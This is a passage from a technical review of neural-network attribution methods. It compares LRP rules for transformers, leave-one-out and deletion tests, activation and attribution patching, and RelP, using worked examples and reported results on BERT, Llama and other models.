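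Some methods are now optimized for the test scores. Pahde, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023), proposed searching for the settings that score best in an evaluation framework, and tested this on photographs and on CLEVR-XAI. Zhang, Weaver and Castillo (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, tune LRP with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tries groups of settings and moves toward the more successful ones. The user chooses the target, such as faithfulness or sparseness, and the two may require different settings. Gu, Wang and colleagues report that the methods with the best insertion and deletion scores search directly for the regions whose masking changes the output.

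Tuning LRP's settings to score well on a faithfulness measure is sensible if the goal is to predict what happens when someone masks part of an image. But a high score on that measure is then not independent evidence that the heatmap is right, just as high accuracy on training data is weak evidence that a classifier works on new data. A comparison between tuned LRP and the plain gradient, which has no settings, should use different images and a different measure from those used for tuning.

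## How do the methods compare on transformers?

The networks in the previous sections mostly consist of weighted sums followed by ReLUs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, also multiply activations by each other and divide them by quantities computed from the same input. With these operations, gradient times input no longer adds up to the network's output, and the basic LRP rule has no formula for a product. Researchers have therefore proposed new LRP rules for transformers but disagree about which work best.

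### Why gradient times input stops adding up

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector. Attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and collects them in the matrices Q, K and V. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of the other tokens to get attention logits Z, turns these into weights A that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

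Z = QKᵀ/√d, A = softmax(Z), O = AV

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. Many recent language models, including Llama, also use gating, which multiplies one set of activations by another.

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores from gradient times input add up to the output. Each of these operations breaks that property:

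- **Products**, in attention and in gates. For y = ab, the derivatives are b and a, so both factors get a score of ab and the total is twice the output.
- **Softmax.** With logits of 2 and 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.88, but the scores for the two logits are 0.21 and 0. If both logits rise by 10, the weights stay the same, yet the scores become 1.26 and −1.05.
- **Normalization.** Doubling a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the scores always add up to zero. For example, x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 0.6 at (3, 4), but the scores are 0.384 and −0.384.

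### Two sets of rules for attention

Ali and colleagues proposed a set of rules in 2022 that later papers call CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". The rules hold the attention weights and the standard deviation in each normalization layer constant during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the values, to which the basic or epsilon rule applies, so the values get all the relevance and the queries and keys get none. In the normalization example, holding the denominator at 5 gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. Arras, Puri and colleagues call this version "LRP" in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). They trace the idea to earlier work on recurrent networks, where a similar rule gave all the relevance to a signal and none to the gate that multiplied it.

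AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also holds the standard deviation constant but lets relevance flow into the attention weights. It divides the relevance of every product equally between the two factors. To get from a weight back to the logits, it uses a first-order expansion of the softmax:

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

This formula is the same as gradient times input for the softmax alone, so it does not conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by comparing it to a bias, because a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero.

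To see the difference in a small example, suppose the query is 1, the two keys are 1.10 and 0, and their values are 4 and −4. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 | 5.30 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.82 |

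Of the three methods, only CP-LRP gives scores that add up to 2. But the output depends entirely on the first token getting more attention than the second. If the first key were also 0, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 0. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to this difference in attention. AttnLRP assigns some, but its scores don't add up to exactly 2.

### Both methods as modified gradients

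Neither method needs a special backward pass. Arras and colleagues prove that a programmer can get the same scores by rewriting a few operations in the forward pass, running ordinary backpropagation, and multiplying the gradient by the input. The rewritten operations return the same values as before, so the model's predictions don't change. In the table, "detach" is the PyTorch function that makes backpropagation treat a quantity as a constant.

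| Operation | Replacement | What happens to relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function g(z) | z · detach(g(z)/z) | It passes through unchanged |
| Normalization | (x − mean) / detach(standard deviation) | The layer acts as a linear layer |
| Attention output in CP-LRP | detach(A) · V | All of it goes to the values |
| Product ab in AttnLRP | ½ab + detach(½ab) | Each factor gets half |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | None | It follows gradient times input |

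For a = 3 and b = 4, the modified product is still 6 + 6 = 12. Its derivative with respect to a is now 2 instead of 4, so a gets a score of 2 · 3 = 6, half of the output. The first row uses the ratio φ(z)/z that distinguished LRP from the gradient in the earlier comparison of activation functions. The ratio stays finite near zero in most transformers because their usual activation functions, GELU and SiLU, pass through the origin.

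This approach also avoids dividing by small sums, so it doesn't need the ε that stabilizes an explicit LRP implementation. Arras and colleagues timed their implementation of AttnLRP against the toolbox from AttnLRP's inventors, which replaces the backward function of every layer. Their implementation was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters.

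### The order of multiplication changes AttnLRP's scores

AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

If the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication assigns 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂. The product's 12 is then split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the program computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, the scores are (12, 6, 6).

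Plain gradient times input gives every input a score of 24, and AttnLRP's modified gradient halves this score at each multiplication between the input and the output. An input's score therefore depends on how many multiplications it passes through, which the programmer chooses. Leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24) for both versions, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (8, 8, 8) for both.

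You et al. then tested the effect on a small attention network without softmax, which can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same result. After training on small images of handwritten digits, the network reached 85% accuracy. Both versions used the same weights, but AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so they were not accurate by this measure.

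It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary transformers, because the softmax sits between the two multiplications and a programmer can't regroup them in the same way. The example does show that the equal split is a convention, and that it would give different scores if the same calculation were arranged differently.

### Agreement with leave-one-out on BERT

In their main experiment, You and colleagues used versions of BERT trained to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The texts were single sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from the IMDB dataset. For each text, they hid one token at a time from the attention layers, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's scores.

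The comparison also includes deletion tests that remove tokens in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest. When the lowest-scoring tokens go first, the output should stay high for as long as possible. The deletion score is the difference between the two results, so higher is better. Attention Rollout, one of the methods in the table, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers without using the value vectors.

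| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: lowest first (higher is better) | SST: highest first (lower is better) | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
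| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had a slightly better deletion score. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better on both measures, though its correlation was barely higher. Integrated Gradients did worst on every measure except one. Its deletion score on IMDB was negative, meaning that removing its lowest-scoring tokens first did more damage than removing its highest-scoring tokens first.

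You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error, because CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, matches leave-one-out better. They suggest two reasons. First, the softmax produces equal weights even when all the logits are equal, and LRP may distribute relevance for this default behavior. Second, when logits are large but similar, the slope of the softmax at that point poorly predicts what happens when a token is removed. However, CP-LRP also skips the equal split between weights and values, so the improvement could come partly from that, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the other two.

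### Why the two tests disagree

A method can become more similar to leave-one-out without improving its deletion score, so the SST results look contradictory if both tests are taken to measure faithfulness. Leave-one-out correlates perfectly with itself by definition, but its deletion score on SST is only 0.78, below both forms of LRP.

One likely reason is that words in a review often repeat the same evidence. Suppose a review contains "superb", "masterful" and "pleasant". One or both of the first two words add 4 to the output, and "pleasant" adds 1, so the output is 5. Removing either "superb" or "masterful" alone changes nothing, because the other is still there, so the leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 1). The Shapley values, which average each word's contribution over all orders of adding the words, are (2, 2, 1). The two sets of scores have a correlation of −1.

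| Scores | Outputs, highest first | Outputs, lowest first | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (0, 0, 1) | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 5, 5, 1, 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values (2, 2, 1) | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values do better on the deletion test because the test removes words one after another and eventually removes both "superb" and "masterful". Leave-one-out puts each word back before removing the next, so it never removes both at once. The correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order.

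You and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their IMDB results fit it. IMDB's full reviews offer many more chances for repetition, and on them leave-one-out's deletion score was less than half that of either LRP method. The IMDB deletion test also differed from leave-one-out in that it removed tokens in blocks of 16 rather than one at a time.

On SST, AttnLRP did best on the half of the deletion score that tests which tokens to remove first, with a result of 0.05 compared to 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP did better on the other half, which tests which tokens to leave until last. In this experiment, AttnLRP was therefore the better choice for finding the few words behind a prediction, and CP-LRP was better for finding words that can safely be removed.

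### Which layers matter

To locate the problem, You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP's to the rest. On SST, using CP-LRP's treatment in only the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than using it in all 12, while using it in only the first six raised the correlation to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

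The IMDB results are less clear. Using CP-LRP's treatment only in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The best results, about 0.30, came from using it in the first seven to nine layers. The middle layers helped on both datasets, but the last ones did not.

In the same experiment on SST, applying CP-LRP's treatment in layers 3 to 12 gave a deletion score of 0.95, better than either method alone. Extending it to the first two layers reduced the score to 0.79. Since changing two layers moved the score by 0.16, a gap as small as the 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is weak evidence that either method is better.

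You et al. acknowledge that they studied only a toy formula, BERT and a simple attention network, with one set of choices for the LRP rules. Hiding tokens may also produce texts unlike those the model saw in training, which would affect the leave-one-out scores they use as the reference. They suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, much as users merge batch normalization into a neighboring layer, but they don't offer replacement rules.

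### Finding the subject of a sentence

Arras and colleagues avoided removing tokens by using a task where grammar determines the right answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not "cabinet". They collected about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences for each type of model, each with at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb. They applied the attribution methods to the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, for example "are" minus "is", and checked whether the highest scores fell on the subject.

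The table shows the mean reciprocal rank over the sentences that the model got right. The reciprocal rank for a sentence is 1 if a subject token has the highest score, 1/2 if the highest-scoring subject token ranks second, and so on. ALTI-Logit adds up each layer's contributions to the logit. Like CP-LRP, it treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers. "Gradient size" is the total magnitude of the derivatives for each token.

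| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient size | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
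| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

No method is best on all three model families. AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama, ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, and plain gradient size is about as good as AttnLRP on BERT. CP-LRP does better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse on BERT and Llama. Within each family, the ranking is much the same for the larger and smaller models, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Arras and colleagues could not explain them, since most components of the models are similar.

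Gradient times input does poorly everywhere, and on GPT-2 small it is no better than random scores. It would equal the basic LRP rule in a ReLU network, but on the smaller Llama model, changing how the backward pass treats attention, normalization and activation functions raises the result from 0.41 to 0.81. This is much stronger evidence for LRP's rules than the image experiments provided, where the gain over a signed gradient method was often small or untested.

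The benchmark has limits. A program identified the subjects, and it makes some mistakes. A model could also use other clues to the right verb form, such as the word "both" before the subject, and a faithful method would then highlight those too. Mislabeled subjects can change the scores a great deal. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small in an earlier version of the test, which took the first subject in each sentence even if it belonged to a different verb. With the correct subjects, it scores 0.81.

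The results also depend on the measure. Arras and colleagues also counted how often the subject's tokens had positive scores and all other tokens had zero or negative ones. Gradient times input did best, at about 0.5 to 0.6, but random scores reached 0.5 and most other methods did worse than random. They concluded that the measure is based on a false assumption, because words other than the subject can legitimately support the right verb form.

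### Explaining the mistakes of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested LRP on errors that small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) made on ordinary benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track, then used LRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

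In one case, the model was instructed to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it wrote a comma. Gradients gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP and CP-LRP emphasized "not allowed" and "commas".

To compare the methods more systematically, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring input tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

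| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Cases in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues call this a "fix", which overstates the result. An error counts as fixed as soon as any other token ranks first, whether or not that token leads to a correct answer, and masking the word "commas" would hardly teach a model to leave commas out. In this test, LRP was more efficient than the gradient at finding tokens that strongly influenced the error. They consider the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP marginal and say that either would have served their purpose.

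They also found that AttnLRP's scores were slightly more concentrated. Its ten highest-scoring tokens received 52% of the total attribution on average, compared with 51% for CP-LRP and 44% for the gradient. Concentrated scores are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily more faithful. These figures exclude special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a message. Models often attend heavily to the first token whatever the text contains, so it can receive a very high score that means little to a reader.

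The cases were also easier to explain than most. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of the original failures had a clear first error, an alternative that led to a correct answer, and a large enough difference between the two logits. Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the model's layers.

When larger Qwen3 models processed the same texts, the relevance of the instructions became negative, meaning that it counted against the wrong token. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models give more weight to what the user asked. Part of the change would occur anyway, because LRP scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which is negative when a model gives the right token the higher logit. It is more informative that much of the change fell on the instructions, since it could have fallen on other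 parts of the text.

### A test that also chose the rules

LRP's advantage was larger in a study of models that classify cells by their gene activity. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on two kinds of transformer. Cell2Sentence adapts a language model to read a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active, while scGPT reads the genes and their measured activity. The study used a two-way deletion test like the one on BERT, and higher scores are again better.

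| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia, 410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2, 2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights held constant | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient times input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this test to choose LRP over the other methods and then to choose the combination of LRP rules for each model, so the winning scores are not an independent measure of how good the chosen rules are. They kept the attention weights constant for Gemma 2 and used AttnLRP for the other two models, in each case the higher-scoring option in the table.

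LRP ranks first on all three models whichever of these two options is chosen. On Gemma 2 and scGPT, its lead is probably too large to be explained by this kind of selection. But on Pythia, the weaker LRP version is only 0.04 ahead of Integrated Gradients. A different baseline for Integrated Gradients, or different LRP rules for the other layers, could plausibly reverse that order.

The table also confirms that Integrated Gradients is unpredictable on transformers. It comes close to LRP on one model and does much worse than random scores on another. An unsuitable baseline may be the cause, although the experiment doesn't test this.

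Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran a test with known answers by simulating 128 genes and choosing which genes regulated which others. They trained a model to predict what happens when one gene's activity changes. The relevance of the model's input genes identified direct regulatory links better than chance, but not whether a link increased or decreased activity. The relevance of a separate input that told the model which gene had changed did better, but only about as well as reading the links off the model's predictions. The links were far clearer in the simulated data than in either that relevance or the predictions, so the model had probably learned them only in part, and a faithful attribution can't recover links the model hasn't learned.

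### How much text the test keeps

The results of tests on text also depend on how many words the tests remove. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine "soft" tests, which scale the attribution scores to between 0 and 1 and use them as probabilities instead of strictly ranking the tokens. A sufficiency test randomly keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the remaining text preserves the model's output. A comprehensiveness test removes each token with that probability and measures how much the output changes.

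A method can do well just by giving high scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. The order and proportions are the same, but the first method keeps 60% of the tokens on average and the second only 30%, so the first will usually preserve the output better.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text. For example, α = 0.5 turns scores of 0.64 and 0.16 into 0.8 and 0.4, raising the average from 0.4 to 0.6. They repeat the test for different shares because one method may be good at finding a few sufficient words while another is better at finding all the words that matter.

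The Grad-ELLM paper used the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral models to compare several gradient methods with Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency. The ranking also depended on the test for BERT on SST, where AttnLRP was ahead when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first, but CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first. On IMDB, CP-LRP was ahead in both directions, though only barely when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first. A claim that one method is the most faithful on transformers is therefore incomplete without the dataset, the direction of removal and the amount of text that remained.

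Huang and Chan also distinguish between two ways of running the altered text through the model. The model can recompute its attention weights, or the tester can fix them at their values for the original text, so that only the content of the removed tokens changes. CP-LRP assumes fixed weights, so fixing them would probably give it an advantage over AttnLRP. If the weights are recomputed, removing a token can also change how the model distributes its attention, an effect that only AttnLRP is designed to account for.

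## Do the methods find the internal parts that cause an output?

Attribution methods can score a network's internal parts as well as its inputs. In a transformer, these parts might be single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel within each layer. Researchers can compare the scores for internal parts with a direct measurement called activation patching.

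### Measuring the effect of one part

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way. A standard task, indirect object identification, uses pairs such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and the same text with the names swapped. The correct next word is "Mary" for the first prompt and "John" for the second. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the first prompt again with one part's activation replaced by its value from the second. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls from 3 to 1, the effect of that part is −2.

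Agreement with the effects measured by activation patching is stronger evidence than a good deletion curve. A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores, and each method produces its own sequence of altered inputs. Activation patching measures the size and sign of each part's effect, and these measurements are the same whichever attribution method is being tested. The replacement value also comes from a real prompt, so unlike a gray square in a photograph, it occurs in normal use.

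The effects still depend on the second prompt. A part that behaves the same way in both prompts has no measured effect, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. Swapping the names therefore can't reveal the parts that recognize a sentence about giving.

The direction of patching matters too. An example is the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with (1, 1) and (0, 0) as the inputs of the two runs. Copying x₁ = 0 into the (1, 1) run leaves the output at 1, so x₁ has no effect. Copying x₁ = 1 into the (0, 0) run raises the output from 0 to 1. Like leave-one-out scores, patching one part at a time can therefore miss two parts that do the same job. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete account would require patching every combination of parts, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n parts.

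Even testing parts one at a time is slow, because each part needs its own run. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) timed activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Patching took about 90 minutes on a set of reading-comprehension questions, compared to about 2 minutes for the paper's own method, which needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt.

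### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. Let M be the measured output, a the activation of a part in the first run, and a + δ its activation in the second. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∂M/∂a

The estimate is the change in a part's activation between the two runs, multiplied by the gradient. This is gradient times input applied to an internal part, with the second run as the baseline. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every part.

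The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from a to a + δ. Nanda found that the estimate fails notably for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. The activations there are large, and the layer normalization that follows is nonlinear. The estimate also fails for the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. That layer acts as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and a linear approximation of it can be unstable.

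In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways that attribution patching can miss important parts. It still did better than every other fast approximation they tested except their own corrected version.

### Replacing the gradient with LRP's coefficient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. This is the coefficient c that appeared in the proof that the basic rule equals gradient times input, where the relevance of a neuron was its activation times c. They call the method relevance patching, or RelP:

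RelP score = δ · c

It needs the same three passes as attribution patching. For linear layers, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule, which leaves the gradient unchanged. They changed the backward pass only at normalization layers, activation functions and any gates, using the rules from the previous section. They used no special rule for attention.

The two estimates differ in the normalization example from the previous section. At (a, b) = (3, 4), y = a/√(a² + b²) is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096), while the LRP coefficients are (0.2, 0).

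| Change | Activation patching | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 3 to 0 | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| a from 3 to 6 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| b from 4 to 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 |

RelP's estimate is exact in the first row and less accurate than the gradient's in the other two. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that LRP's coefficient gives the better estimate, so the two have to be compared on real models.

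Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, with the names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. On eight language models, they measured effects with activation patching and correlated them with the estimates from attribution patching and from RelP. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates are proportional to the effects, apart from an added constant.

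| Model | Feed-forward outputs: gradient | Feed-forward outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
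| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking difference was in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, where the gradient's estimates had almost no linear relationship with the measured effects and RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. For attention outputs, RelP raised the correlation by at most 0.03 on five models and lowered it slightly on GPT-2 Small, mostly because the gradient was already accurate on these models. RelP helped much more on GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, where the gradient did badly.

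These are the clearest results in favor of LRP over the gradient so far, because the test compared each estimate with a measured effect. But it applied all the rules together, so it doesn't show which one helped. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved on the gradient, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62.

A high correlation can also hide errors. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, and a few parts with large effects can dominate it. Jantsch and colleagues compared their method, which also works backward through a linearized transformer, with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. The method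 is therefore much better at finding the important heads than at ordering the rest.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that users must choose rules for each type of model, which attribution patching doesn't require. They tested only single-token predictions on matched pairs of prompts, and leave free-form text and cases with no obvious second prompt for future work. Even with matched pairs, users can take RelP's coefficients from either prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes them from the altered prompt instead of the original, which corresponds to patching in the opposite direction.

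### Correcting the gradient instead

Another way to improve attribution patching is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the estimate

δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the normalization example, this changes the estimate for setting a to zero from −0.384 to −0.591, close to the true −0.6. But for setting b to zero, it changes a good estimate of 0.384 to 0.561, when the true effect is 0.4. To prevent such overshooting, Zhang and Wang also split the change into several smaller steps and correct each one.

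They measured the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows four of their 14 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
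| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

There are no Integrated Gradients results for the two larger models because applying the method to each head separately would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. The five-step correction matches it on the smaller models and is still practical to run on the larger ones, but even the corrected estimates are poor on factual recall.

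Such errors can change which parts a researcher considers important. One attention head in GPT-2, known to detect repeated names, had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th under attribution patching. The method underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched part. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, and using it as a correction produced errors above 750%. They did not compare their method with RelP, so it is unclear whether adding a second-order term or changing the backward pass gives better estimates for the same computation.

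Accuracy on one model also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots. On GR00T N1.7, its estimates correlated at 0.946 with the measured effects. On π0.5, for one type of altered input, it predicted the largest positive effect of all, but the measured effect was negative.

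### From single parts to circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of parts that together produce some behavior. Many look for circuits among the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They hope each feature will be easier to interpret than a single neuron.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on such features in Pythia-70M. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They used 300 examples to score the features, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their average activations, and tested the resulting circuit on 100 other examples. The faithfulness of a circuit was

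(output with the circuit − output with everything replaced) / (full output − output with everything replaced)

If the three outputs are 3.4, 1 and 4, the circuit has a faithfulness of 2.4/3 = 0.8. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, and its neuron circuits were more faithful. RelP needed one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needed 10 steps. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's behavior, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

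This is weaker evidence than the correlations with activation patching because it tests a whole set of parts at once, much like a deletion test. But unlike patching the parts one at a time, it tests whether they work together.

The closest thing to a replication is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). They developed the same method at the same time, so they were not neutral testers, and their version also holds attention weights constant. On the same kind of task with Llama 3.1 8B, it produced better circuits than Integrated Gradients with 10 steps in almost all settings. The exception was autoencoder features of the residual stream. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuits, far fewer than on Pythia-70M, though the two studies measured neurons at different points in the feed-forward layer.

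The researchers also checked some of the neurons by changing their activations. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They picked out six groups of neurons with high RelP scores, and steering five of these groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

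A method trained only to find good circuits can do better still. *Matryoshka attribution* learns the scores by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random number of parts to keep, moves the others toward their values from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On a public benchmark with four language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, it outperformed every method in the comparison, including Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP. Because the training objective closely resembles the benchmark's measure, this result is good evidence that the method finds effective circuits, but not that each part's score equals its individual effect.

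### Attributions for autoencoder features

A method that finds good circuits may still score individual features wrongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested feature scores on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a review was positive, then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based score to explain the probes' predictions.

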